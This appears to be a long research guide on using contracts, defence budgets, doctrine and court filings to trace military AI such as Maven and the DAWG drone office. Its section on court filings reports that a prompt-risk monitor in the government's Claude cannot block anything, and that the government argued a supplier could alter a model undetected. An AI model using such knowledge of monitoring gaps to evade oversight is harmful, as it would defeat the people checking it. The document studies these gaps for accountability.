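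Companies that supply only a component are still hard to find. The HigherGov record describes the Maven contract as having "No Subcontracting Possibilities", yet Anthropic's model Claude powered the system's language functions. Palantir may have licensed the model in a way that doesn't count as a subcontract. As with Google, a researcher who read only the main contract would not have found the company whose AI was in use.

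### What the buyer asked for

The statement of work, which sets out what the supplier must deliver, is the most useful part of a contract for assessing safety. Researchers can look there for the tests the system must pass, the data the testers will use and the required score. Other useful clauses cover monitoring after a software update, human approval of the system's output, and logs of those approvals. A clause that requires a test report doesn't show that the system passed, but it identifies a document that researchers can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The request may fail, because the act has broad exemptions for trade secrets and commercial information.

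Sometimes researchers will find nothing because the buyer never set a requirement. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an April 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, using 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the purchases were military: a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle, an Army project for AI infrastructure and testing, an Air Force chatbot, and Maven.

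Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, told the auditors that the Pentagon had first funded the programme without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. They then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. The agency has since begun adding metrics and requirements for model performance before it awards follow-on contracts. If an early Maven contract contains no accuracy figure, that is probably because nobody wrote one rather than because someone concealed it. This finding about the agency's programme doesn't necessarily apply to Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System.

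GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. At the federal disaster agency, officials noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and the agency kept the supplier for another 12 months. Even an outsider with every document about the model would not have learned of the fault. The auditors chose their cases for variety, so the audit can't show how common such gaps are. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that it start collecting lessons.

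An agency can also acquire AI without requiring it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that included a chatbot the supplier had offered as an extra. A search of the agency's requirements for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss such a purchase. Most of the contracts in the audit were for services, which the supplier provides continuously, so the software may change a good deal under the same contract number.

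### What the supplier promises

Researchers can then compare the contract with the supplier's own descriptions. Companies produce brochures and demonstrations to attract buyers. Listed companies such as Palantir also file annual reports with the US securities regulator, which can penalise misleading statements. In these reports, companies must warn investors of risks that a brochure can leave out. Anduril is privately held and doesn't have to publish such reports, so outsiders depend more on its marketing and on news of its funding rounds.

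Researchers can check suppliers' numbers against one another. In 2024 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a congressional committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users and asked for more funding, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and that Palantir claimed the number had doubled every six months for over two years. At that rate Maven would have had only about 10,000 users in November 2024 and 5,000 in May 2024, so Sankar's figure looks too high. He may have counted everyone with an account, while others counted people who regularly log in.

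At the same growth rate, the software would have about 50,000 users in January 2026 and 127,000 in September. This roughly agrees with the official figures Harper reported, of more than 100,000 in September and half that in January. The growth claim is therefore plausible from 2025 on, though the number of users does not show how many of them use the software to choose targets.

Researchers can compare makers' claims across a whole class of weapons. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts compiled one catalogue of air defence systems and another of loitering munitions. Using open specifications and other public material, they recorded which of each system's functions, such as detecting, tracking and attacking a target, its maker described as automated. Such catalogues can show which functions makers advertise and how these change from one generation to the next, but not whether the functions work or which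 of them a unit switches on.

Makers have reasons to distort these descriptions. A company gains by exaggerating what its weapon can do alone when selling to an army, and by stressing the operator's role when facing a journalist or a regulator. STM advertised the machine learning in the Kargu-2, then emphasised the person who presses the button after the UN report. Makers commonly exaggerate ordinary specifications too. Toh and Ayoub report that AI-powered drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups struggled to reach their advertised ranges.

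A catalogue entry should include the date, the intended audience and the exact function described. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. This statement leaves as many questions unanswered as Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions.

### Chinese military purchasing

China publishes some of its military purchasing records, partly to attract civilian companies. The best-known studies of these records come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning*, published in October 2021, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 purchase records that units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned arms companies published in 2020. According to CSET, the researchers sorted the contracts by hand into seven uses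 and checked the result with an AI research assistant. They also released the underlying notices so that others could repeat the sorting, according to *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

CSET concluded that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military. This was a bold conclusion, because the researchers had to allow for classified purchases they could not see. The purchase notices it used also cover only April to November 2020, before armies began buying large language models on a significant scale, so the study is now mainly useful as history.

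In a larger study published in September 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, then classified each notice in two ways, by the words in its title and with a language model. A person decided the cases where the two disagreed.

At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more and found that nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned arms companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still held 11 of the top 15 places on the list. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, so most of these were small contracts.

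The study counted any notice that "may involve" AI as "AI-related", including notices for data collection and for hardware that could support AI. Its title keywords included "data", "analysis" and "experiment". The total is therefore not a count of AI weapons. The study also relied on companies' own statements about who owned them, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the apparently private companies have hidden links to the state.

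A set of notices from January to April 2023 is also missing. The number for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but the figures give 20%. The rise may partly reflect a change in what the PLA chose to publish.

Award notices show suppliers and prices but little about what the product does, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. The researchers translated them with a language model and read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for decision-support systems for targeting. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments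 and prototypes.

A request shows only what a buyer wanted. The contract may never have been awarded, or the supplier may have failed to deliver. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The originals are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers can't check its quotations. The researchers do invite questions about sources.

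CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) draws on procurement documents to argue for such limits. The documents are reasonable evidence that the PLA wants advanced American chips. Researchers would need delivery records or the hardware itself to show how many it has obtained.

### Where the records fail

American records have many of the same gaps. Public databases leave out classified contracts, and the Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI projects secret. Toh and Ayoub's appendix, for example, lists the obligation as unknown for a special operations contract with Palantir worth up to $463 million. For a $708 million deal to label data, partly for Maven, it gives neither an obligation nor a contract number.

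Other transaction agreements are making suppliers harder to trace. Pentagon spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made them one of two default routes for buying software. They exempt companies from many of the usual cost disclosures. About half of them go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and the records don't always name every member or show how they divided the money. A researcher may find that a consortium received $50 million for autonomous drones and still not know which company wrote the software.

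When an agency buys software through a reseller, the record may name the reseller and omit the developer. Searching for the product's name can help. The reseller's list of partners can too, but a partnership only suggests which product the agency bought.

Keyword searches miss public contracts when their descriptions are vague. The 2024 announcement describes the Maven contract as a "prototype", the government's database entry lists it as a production follow-on, and the 2025 announcement mentions only software licences. The contract's industry code is for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. None of these descriptions includes the words "targeting" or "artificial intelligence".

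Toh and Ayoub also found that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system from public databases. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of every record on the day they find it. They should be cautious about treating a removal as evidence of wrongdoing, since officials may have been correcting a mistake or protecting an operation.

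Even a complete contract file would leave the most important questions open. A signed contract with obligated funds is strong evidence that an armed force bought something, and the statement of work is strong evidence of what it was for. Evidence that a system was fielded usually comes from other sources, such as the official count of Maven's users.

Performance is even harder to infer, as the Army's headset shows. The 2021 contract with Microsoft was worth up to $22 billion. A year later the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. In 2023 a congressman disclosed that it had caused at least one physical impairment in most of the soldiers who tried it. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and in March 2026 the Army had still not chosen an effective prototype.

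## Reading defence budgets

A contract enters the public record only after an armed force has chosen a supplier. The budget request comes earlier and covers more: what the force wants to develop, what it expects to pay each year and, often, when it plans to test the result. The Department of War keeps budget documents for every fiscal year since 1998 on its comptroller's website. The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in 2026.

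### How a justification book works

The best starting point is the R-1, a table of the Pentagon's research and development money. Each row is a program element, the numbered line under which the Pentagon describes and funds one activity. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in 2025 to speed up the mass production of drones, as 0604539D8Z. The 06 stands for research and development, and the ending identifies the organisation that holds the money: D8Z for the Office of the Secretary, A for the Army, F for the Air Force.

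The R-1 lists only titles and amounts. The explanations are in the justification books, where each element's entry opens with its mission and a table of costs, sometimes with forecasts for four more years. The entry then divides the element into projects and, under the heading "Accomplishments/Planned Programs", officials describe what each project did with last year's money and what it will do with next year's. For example, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Applied Research for the Advancement of S&T Priorities* (2015) lists "predictive models of operator trust, understanding, and overload" among its accomplishments, so the Pentagon was paying for research on human control more than a decade ago.

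For projects past the early research stage, the budget books usually add a quarterly schedule and a cost breakdown that includes a category for test and evaluation. Someone interested in safety should read these pages first.

To follow an activity over several years, researchers should use the element number, because the row number changes. The 2015 project above was in row 11 of the R-1 for fiscal 2016, and its element is in row 20 for fiscal 2027. Researchers can then compare what officials planned in one book with what they reported in the next. If officials promise an operational test "next year" in three consecutive books, the test is falling behind schedule.

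Row titles are a poor guide to how much money a particular system receives. The 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, but no title in the R-1's section for defence-wide agencies contains the word "Maven", and the one row named after the Joint Fires Network accounts for $35 million of that total. The rest must be under other titles or in other parts of the budget, such as procurement.

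### From a request to a payment

A budget request is only a proposal. Congress normally responds with an authorization act, which sets policy and approves amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. Lawmakers can change any line in either act. The Department of Defense then publishes a table, such as the *FY 2025 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions*, that shows the original request beside Congress's changes and the final amount.

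A third law, passed in July 2025, supplied $65.5 billion of the Pentagon's $210.4 billion for research in fiscal 2026, so anyone who reads only the annual act will miss nearly a third of that year's total. Congress passed it through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Budget documents label the reconciliation money "mandatory" and the annual money "discretionary".

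Even money that Congress has granted may remain unspent for a long time. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Pentagon had legally committed only half of the reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

DAWG replaced Replicator, an earlier programme for cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Its funding so far looks like this:

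| Stage | Amount for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, annual appropriations act | Nothing |
| Fiscal 2026, reconciliation law | $225.9 million |
| Fiscal 2027 request, annual budget | $1.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House and Senate authorization bills, House appropriations bill | $1.0 billion each |
| Senate appropriations bill | An additional $3 billion |

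The $225.9 million comes from the Pentagon's plan for spending the reconciliation money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains that the law came without the usual report linking its provisions to budget lines, so lawmakers may never have voted on that amount for DAWG.

DefenseScoop (2026) calculated that DAWG's budget would rise by more than 24,000%, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation compares money received with money requested, and 98% of the request depends on a new reconciliation law. In November, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said there was no time left to pass one (Beinart, 2026). Congress had not settled the annual appropriations either. If the Senate's version of those prevails, DAWG will get about $4 billion, or 7% of the request.

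The starting figure is also misleadingly low, because most of the money for drones in fiscal 2026 was on other lines. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" that year. That is 59 times what DAWG received. An official told Task & Purpose that the new request "consolidates" uncrewed efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance. The R-1 row just above DAWG's, for common development of uncrewed systems, drops from $1.01 billion to $37 million. Adding that row to DAWG's in both years reduces the rise from 24,000% to about 4,300%.

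Next year's figures may mislead in the opposite direction. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, says the committee has spread its drone and counter-drone money across the armed services. Some of DAWG's funding might then appear under Army, Navy or Air Force numbers, so a researcher who checked only 0604539D8Z could wrongly report a cut. The committee also calls the office the Defense Autonomous *Working* Group, so a thorough search should include both names.

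A provision in the Senate authorization bill could produce more evidence by restricting DAWG's funds, and the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required.

### Looking for the testing

The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts: $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that lets the systems work together, and $4.3 billion for personnel and training. The whole sum is in the research budget, but a large part of it is for purchases.

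None of the five parts has a separate amount for testing. The description of the software money mentions "parallel development and test activities", so testing could take up most of the $4.5 billion or very little of it. The overview gives no date for an operational test or fielding, and refers readers to classified material for more. DAWG's entry in the justification book is the obvious next place to look.

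Operational tests also have a budget of their own. A central test office oversees them, and HigherGov notes that a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the office has finished its evaluation. Systems outside that category, which can include software and cheap drones, don't face the same barrier. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for a third of what the office had received the year before, after steep cuts by Defense Secretary Hegseth that Defense Daily has reported. Other lines with testing in their titles moved differently:

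| Line in the R-1 | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Central test office: operational testing | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Central test office: live-fire testing | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Central test office: test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
| Live-fire testing, Office of the Secretary | 0 | 9.0 |
| Test science and technology | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central investment in test facilities and equipment | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
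| Joint test environment | 439.7 | 234.7 |
| Developmental testing | 37.0 | 35.1 |

Live-fire tests measure how well equipment survives attack and how much damage weapons do. The Pentagon seems to have moved some of this work, because the old and new budget lines have nearly the same code (0605131OTE and 0605131D8Z). But the move explains only $9 million of a $97 million drop.

A writer could truthfully report either that the test office's budget was falling by 67% or that the total for all these lines was rising by 63%. The titles of the growing lines suggest that they pay mostly for test technology and facilities. That spending may well be useful, but it doesn't replace an independent office that can tell Congress a weapon has failed.

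Earlier forecasts help show whether a cut was a change of policy. In its budget for fiscal 2025, the Department of Defense expected to spend $137.8 million on the office's main line in 2027. It later asked for $101.4 million, so officials had not planned this reduction all along. Researchers should also check that the amounts they compare cover the same funding sources. For fiscal 2026, the department requested $416.1 million for the office, including $98 million through reconciliation. The office received $336.1 million, all of it from the annual act.

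The dates in a defence budget can be more revealing than the amounts. If a schedule shows units receiving a targeting system in April and the operational test taking place in October, troops may use the system for six months before anyone has tried it under realistic conditions. The schedule is good evidence that officials planned to deliver the system before testing it, although deliveries often slip and a unit may run its own trials.

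The budget cannot show whether a test was any good or took place in realistic conditions. A test may also have taken place even if one budget line shows no money for it. The armed services fund some tests themselves. HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* describes a separate Air Force line, with a request of $13.9 million for fiscal 2026. A programme can also pay for tests from its own budget element. An outsider who finds no test money for a drone should check all of these places before drawing any conclusion, and even then classified funding may have paid for the work.

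### Why totals for military AI disagree

Estimates of total spending on military AI are much less reliable than figures for a single budget line. AI is usually one component of a larger system, and budgets seldom list its cost separately. Toh and Ayoub give the $13.4 billion request for autonomy in fiscal 2026 and programme costs that "could surpass $75 billion". The first figure includes the airframes of remotely piloted drones but leaves out most AI for intelligence or maintenance.

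The second figure is a forecast over many years and mixes several kinds of money. The four examples that follow it add up to about $66 billion. Nearly half of that is the maximum value of two Army contracts, one for the augmented-reality headset and one for Palantir's software. Another $25 billion is for Golden Dome, a missile shield that will use AI but also needs satellites and interceptors. Neither the first figure nor the second is a good estimate of spending on AI itself, as Toh and Ayoub largely acknowledge for the first.

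Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) uses the same number for a single year's request for drones and defences against them. That total already includes DAWG's $54.6 billion. "Drone Dominance" in the Mandatory Budget Overview is the same money under another name. A researcher who added the three figures could get $183 billion by counting the same money more than once. The Congressional Research Service warns of a similar overlap between the 2027 budget and a separate request for the costs of the Iran war, since both may cover the same weapons.

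Official sources also give different figures. The Mandatory Budget Overview lists $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mainly computing centres, while the Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". These are likely the same initiative, and the figures probably differ because they cover different accounts. The Congressional Research Service counts only procurement and research, and leaves out construction, operations and classified funding.

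Searching defence budgets for "artificial intelligence" can miss relevant work. Three Army research lines with those words in their titles had $68.2 million in fiscal 2026 and have nothing in the 2027 request. Officials probably moved the work to lines with other names, since the Pentagon wants $46 billion for AI computing in the same year. Comparing the justification books for the two years could confirm this.

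Outsiders cannot tell how much of the classified research budget is for AI. The R-1 gives classified programmes the placeholder number 999999999 and shows only their totals, which add up to $58.7 billion in the 2027 request, up from $37.2 billion. The 2027 figure is 17% of all the research money requested.

Outsiders can learn far less from Chinese budgets. China announces a total for defence each year and has sometimes divided it into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, but it publishes no equivalent of the R-1. Researchers therefore cannot follow a Chinese drone programme from year to year or look for money set aside to test it. The purchase notices that CSET collected fill a little of the gap, but they are too incomplete for researchers to compare their total with the American totals.

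## Reading doctrine, policy and contract terms

Contracts and budgets show which systems an armed force bought and when it planned to test them. To learn how people are supposed to use those systems, researchers have to read laws, directives, doctrine, strategies and contract terms. Some of these are more binding than others. The Pentagon must obey a law until Congress changes it, but it can rewrite its own directives. Doctrine guides commanders, who may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A strategy mostly sets priorities, though it can contain orders. A contract binds only the parties that signed it.

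Reading any of these documents closely answers five questions: whom it binds, which systems its definitions cover, exactly what it requires, who may waive the requirement, and what record people leave when they comply. Outsiders often skip the last question, although they can use the answer to work out which documents to ask for.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US rule on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It binds the armed services, the combatant commands and every other part of the department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not bind police forces, border agencies or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

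The 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and mines. Its last exclusion is for systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) does not list this exclusion, so officials added it in 2023. They may only have been stating what they had always assumed, since the first edition was also about weapons.

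The definitions need the most careful reading. An autonomous weapon *can* select and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator is able to step in. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users *intend* only for attacking targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to the glossary, a particular formation of tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not. A drone sent after one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find any T-72 in a valley is autonomous.

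The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on how people intend to use it, so some weapons seem to fit both. For example, a drone may have target-selection software that its unit plans never to switch on. Because the exemption from senior review depends on intended use, evidence from a wreck that a drone could choose its own targets is not enough to prove that the Pentagon had to review it as an autonomous weapon.

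The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let both commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. As a design rule, it governs what a weapon lets people do, not what they do on a particular day. Because it covers commanders, an officer who decides to release a group of drones over an area for an hour may already have exercised the required judgment. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises both editions for this ambiguity. The ambiguity is useful to American diplomats. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

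US policy does not require a human to approve each attack, or a "human in the loop", although many people take the phrase to mean that it does. The directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human action, which would be pointless if it prohibited them.

The directive does set limits. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request more operator input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does leave detailed methods to other guidance, but it requires tests of weapons that use AI, including a check that engineers can reprogram them quickly.

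### Review, exemptions and waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Each time they must verify seven points. By the second review, for example, the developers must have shown that the controls and training let people exercise judgment, and lawyers must have finished their own review.

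Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second and third exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment. Patriot and Aegis would qualify for the second when they intercept missiles. A modified weapon needs a new review only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one and falls outside the original approval. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference, which leaves a lot of discretion over software updates.

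The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the waiver clause sets no expiry date. The clause applies only to the review and the approvals, so a weapon that gets a waiver must still meet the rules on design and testing. A journalist who learns of a waiver can therefore report that the weapon skipped the senior review, but not that it went untested.

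Compliance should leave a trail of records:

| Step in the directive | Record it should produce |
|---|---|
| Treating a weapon as exempt from senior review | A written determination, before development and again before fielding |
| Review before development | The request, the test plans, a preliminary legal review and the decision |
| Review before fielding | Test results, a completed legal review and the decision |
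| Waiver | The request, the Deputy Secretary's decision and a notice to Congress |
| Training | A certification that operators have been trained |
| Monitoring after fielding | Performance data and the results of any further tests |

The directive does not require the department to publish any of these records. But a freedom of information request for a specific record is harder to reject as vague than a request for everything about a weapon's safety.

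The 2023 edition may no longer be in force. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security, a law and policy site, still described the update as pending in late July, and no new edition seems to have been public by early December. The department may be late, or it may have issued a new edition without releasing it. Committee staff should know whether it has issued one, because a December 2023 law requires the department to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days.

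If a new edition appears, researchers should compare it with the old one clause by clause before reporting a change of policy. The 2023 rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits. An official quoted by the Department of War called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change".

### British and Chinese texts

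The closest British equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication on "dependable" AI from November 2024. It calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the American text, but JSP 936 covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to a British system like Maven even though such a system is not a weapon. It also makes senior officers responsible for AI in the main parts of the ministry, so researchers have a post to which they can direct questions. The Cove also quotes a promise of "meaningful human control" from a broader British policy. That policy mainly sets out aims, while JSP 936 contains the instructions, although its term "oversight" sounds weaker than "control".

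China has no known public equivalent. The most often quoted text is a position paper that its diplomats submitted to UN weapons talks in April 2018. It lists five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count, one with an off switch falls outside the definition. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support a ban on such weapons while giving up very little. The paper is also only a negotiating position, not an order to Chinese units.

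Chinese military writings range from binding regulations to opinion columns. The PLA keeps its most important operational regulations internal. Outsiders know, for example, that a new outline for joint operations took effect in 2020, but have not seen the text. Textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy*, written at the PLA's academies, are good evidence of what officers learn. Articles in military newspapers and journals are mostly debate, and many discuss American systems rather than Chinese ones.

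CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of such articles and found Chinese experts worried about technical obstacles to using AI in war. The articles show that specialists discuss these doubts, but they reveal little about how any brigade uses AI. An article deserves more weight if its author holds a relevant post, or if the same idea later appears in a regulation, an exercise or a purchase request like those CSET has collected.

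### The dispute over "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for models free of usage-policy limits on lawful military use. A usage policy is an AI company's list of things its customers may not do with a model. One subsection, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", orders officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the provision cannot use it to hold the Pentagon to directive 3000.09, because the provision refers to law and the directive is only policy, which the department can waive or rewrite.

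The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage terms. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 officials told the company to accept all lawful uses. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, one day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk.

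Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's basic argument was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him that officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious drawback in the middle of an operation. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech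 company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

Anthropic and the government went to court over whether the Pentagon could label the company a security risk and bar contractors from dealing with it. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version of the model without anyone noticing. Judge Rita Lin replied that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

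### What the court filings made public

The lawsuit revealed facts that no contract notice contains. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, as the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The usage policy was therefore never good evidence of how the Pentagon used Claude, because Anthropic itself could not tell whether users were obeying it.

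According to the filings, the department and outside cloud companies also test each new version before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baselines and human responses. The order gives no scores, but researchers now know that evaluations and prompt risk scores exist, so they can ask for them or suggest that a congressional committee do so.

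Most of these technical details come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business and so has an interest in the outcome. But the government had the motive and knowledge to contradict him, and the court found that it had not rebutted his evidence on access to deployed models. When a party retreats from a claim under challenge, that is better evidence than either side's press statements. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, his next declaration omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

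The filings give some support to the claim that Claude was used in an event. Michael complains in a memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations. The order does not identify the operation or describe Claude's part in it. Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

### Where the case stands

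Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's wording points to a different kind of threat.

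Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company said the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling keeps the designation under the 2018 law in place. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

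### OpenAI's published clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published excerpts from it. The excerpts permit use of OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but prohibit it from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI's clause bars its system from directing a weapon only where a rule requires human control of that weapon. The main Pentagon policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment but does not require a human to control each attack, so the clause does not apply unless another rule requires human control. Anthropic's prohibition had no such condition.

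OpenAI has said that the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing. The excerpts support this for testing, because they cite the January 2023 edition of the directive when they call for it. The human-control clause has no date of its own, so a later change in policy might weaken it unless an unpublished part of the contract prevents that.

OpenAI also said it would rely on technical measures, such as running the models only in the cloud with its own safety software. These could restrain a user in a way that contract wording alone cannot, but outsiders have no test results for them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the contract. The contract binds only OpenAI and the Pentagon, so it does not restrict other suppliers' models, and a member of the public who suspected a breach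 probably could not enforce it.

### From the rule to what people did

The main weakness of all these texts is that they are evidence of what people were ordered to do, but not of whether they did it. If a directive was in force throughout a war, citing it cannot show whether people followed it in a particular strike, because it was in force either way. In the terms used earlier, its likelihood ratio for that question is about 1.

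The ban on Anthropic shows how much an order can differ from what happens. In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days, by early September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But according to Judge Lin's August order, the government argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts, and the judge attributed this to her injunction of 26 March. The two accounts may refer to different contracts or dates. Either way, a researcher who had read only the removal order could not safely conclude that Claude had been removed.

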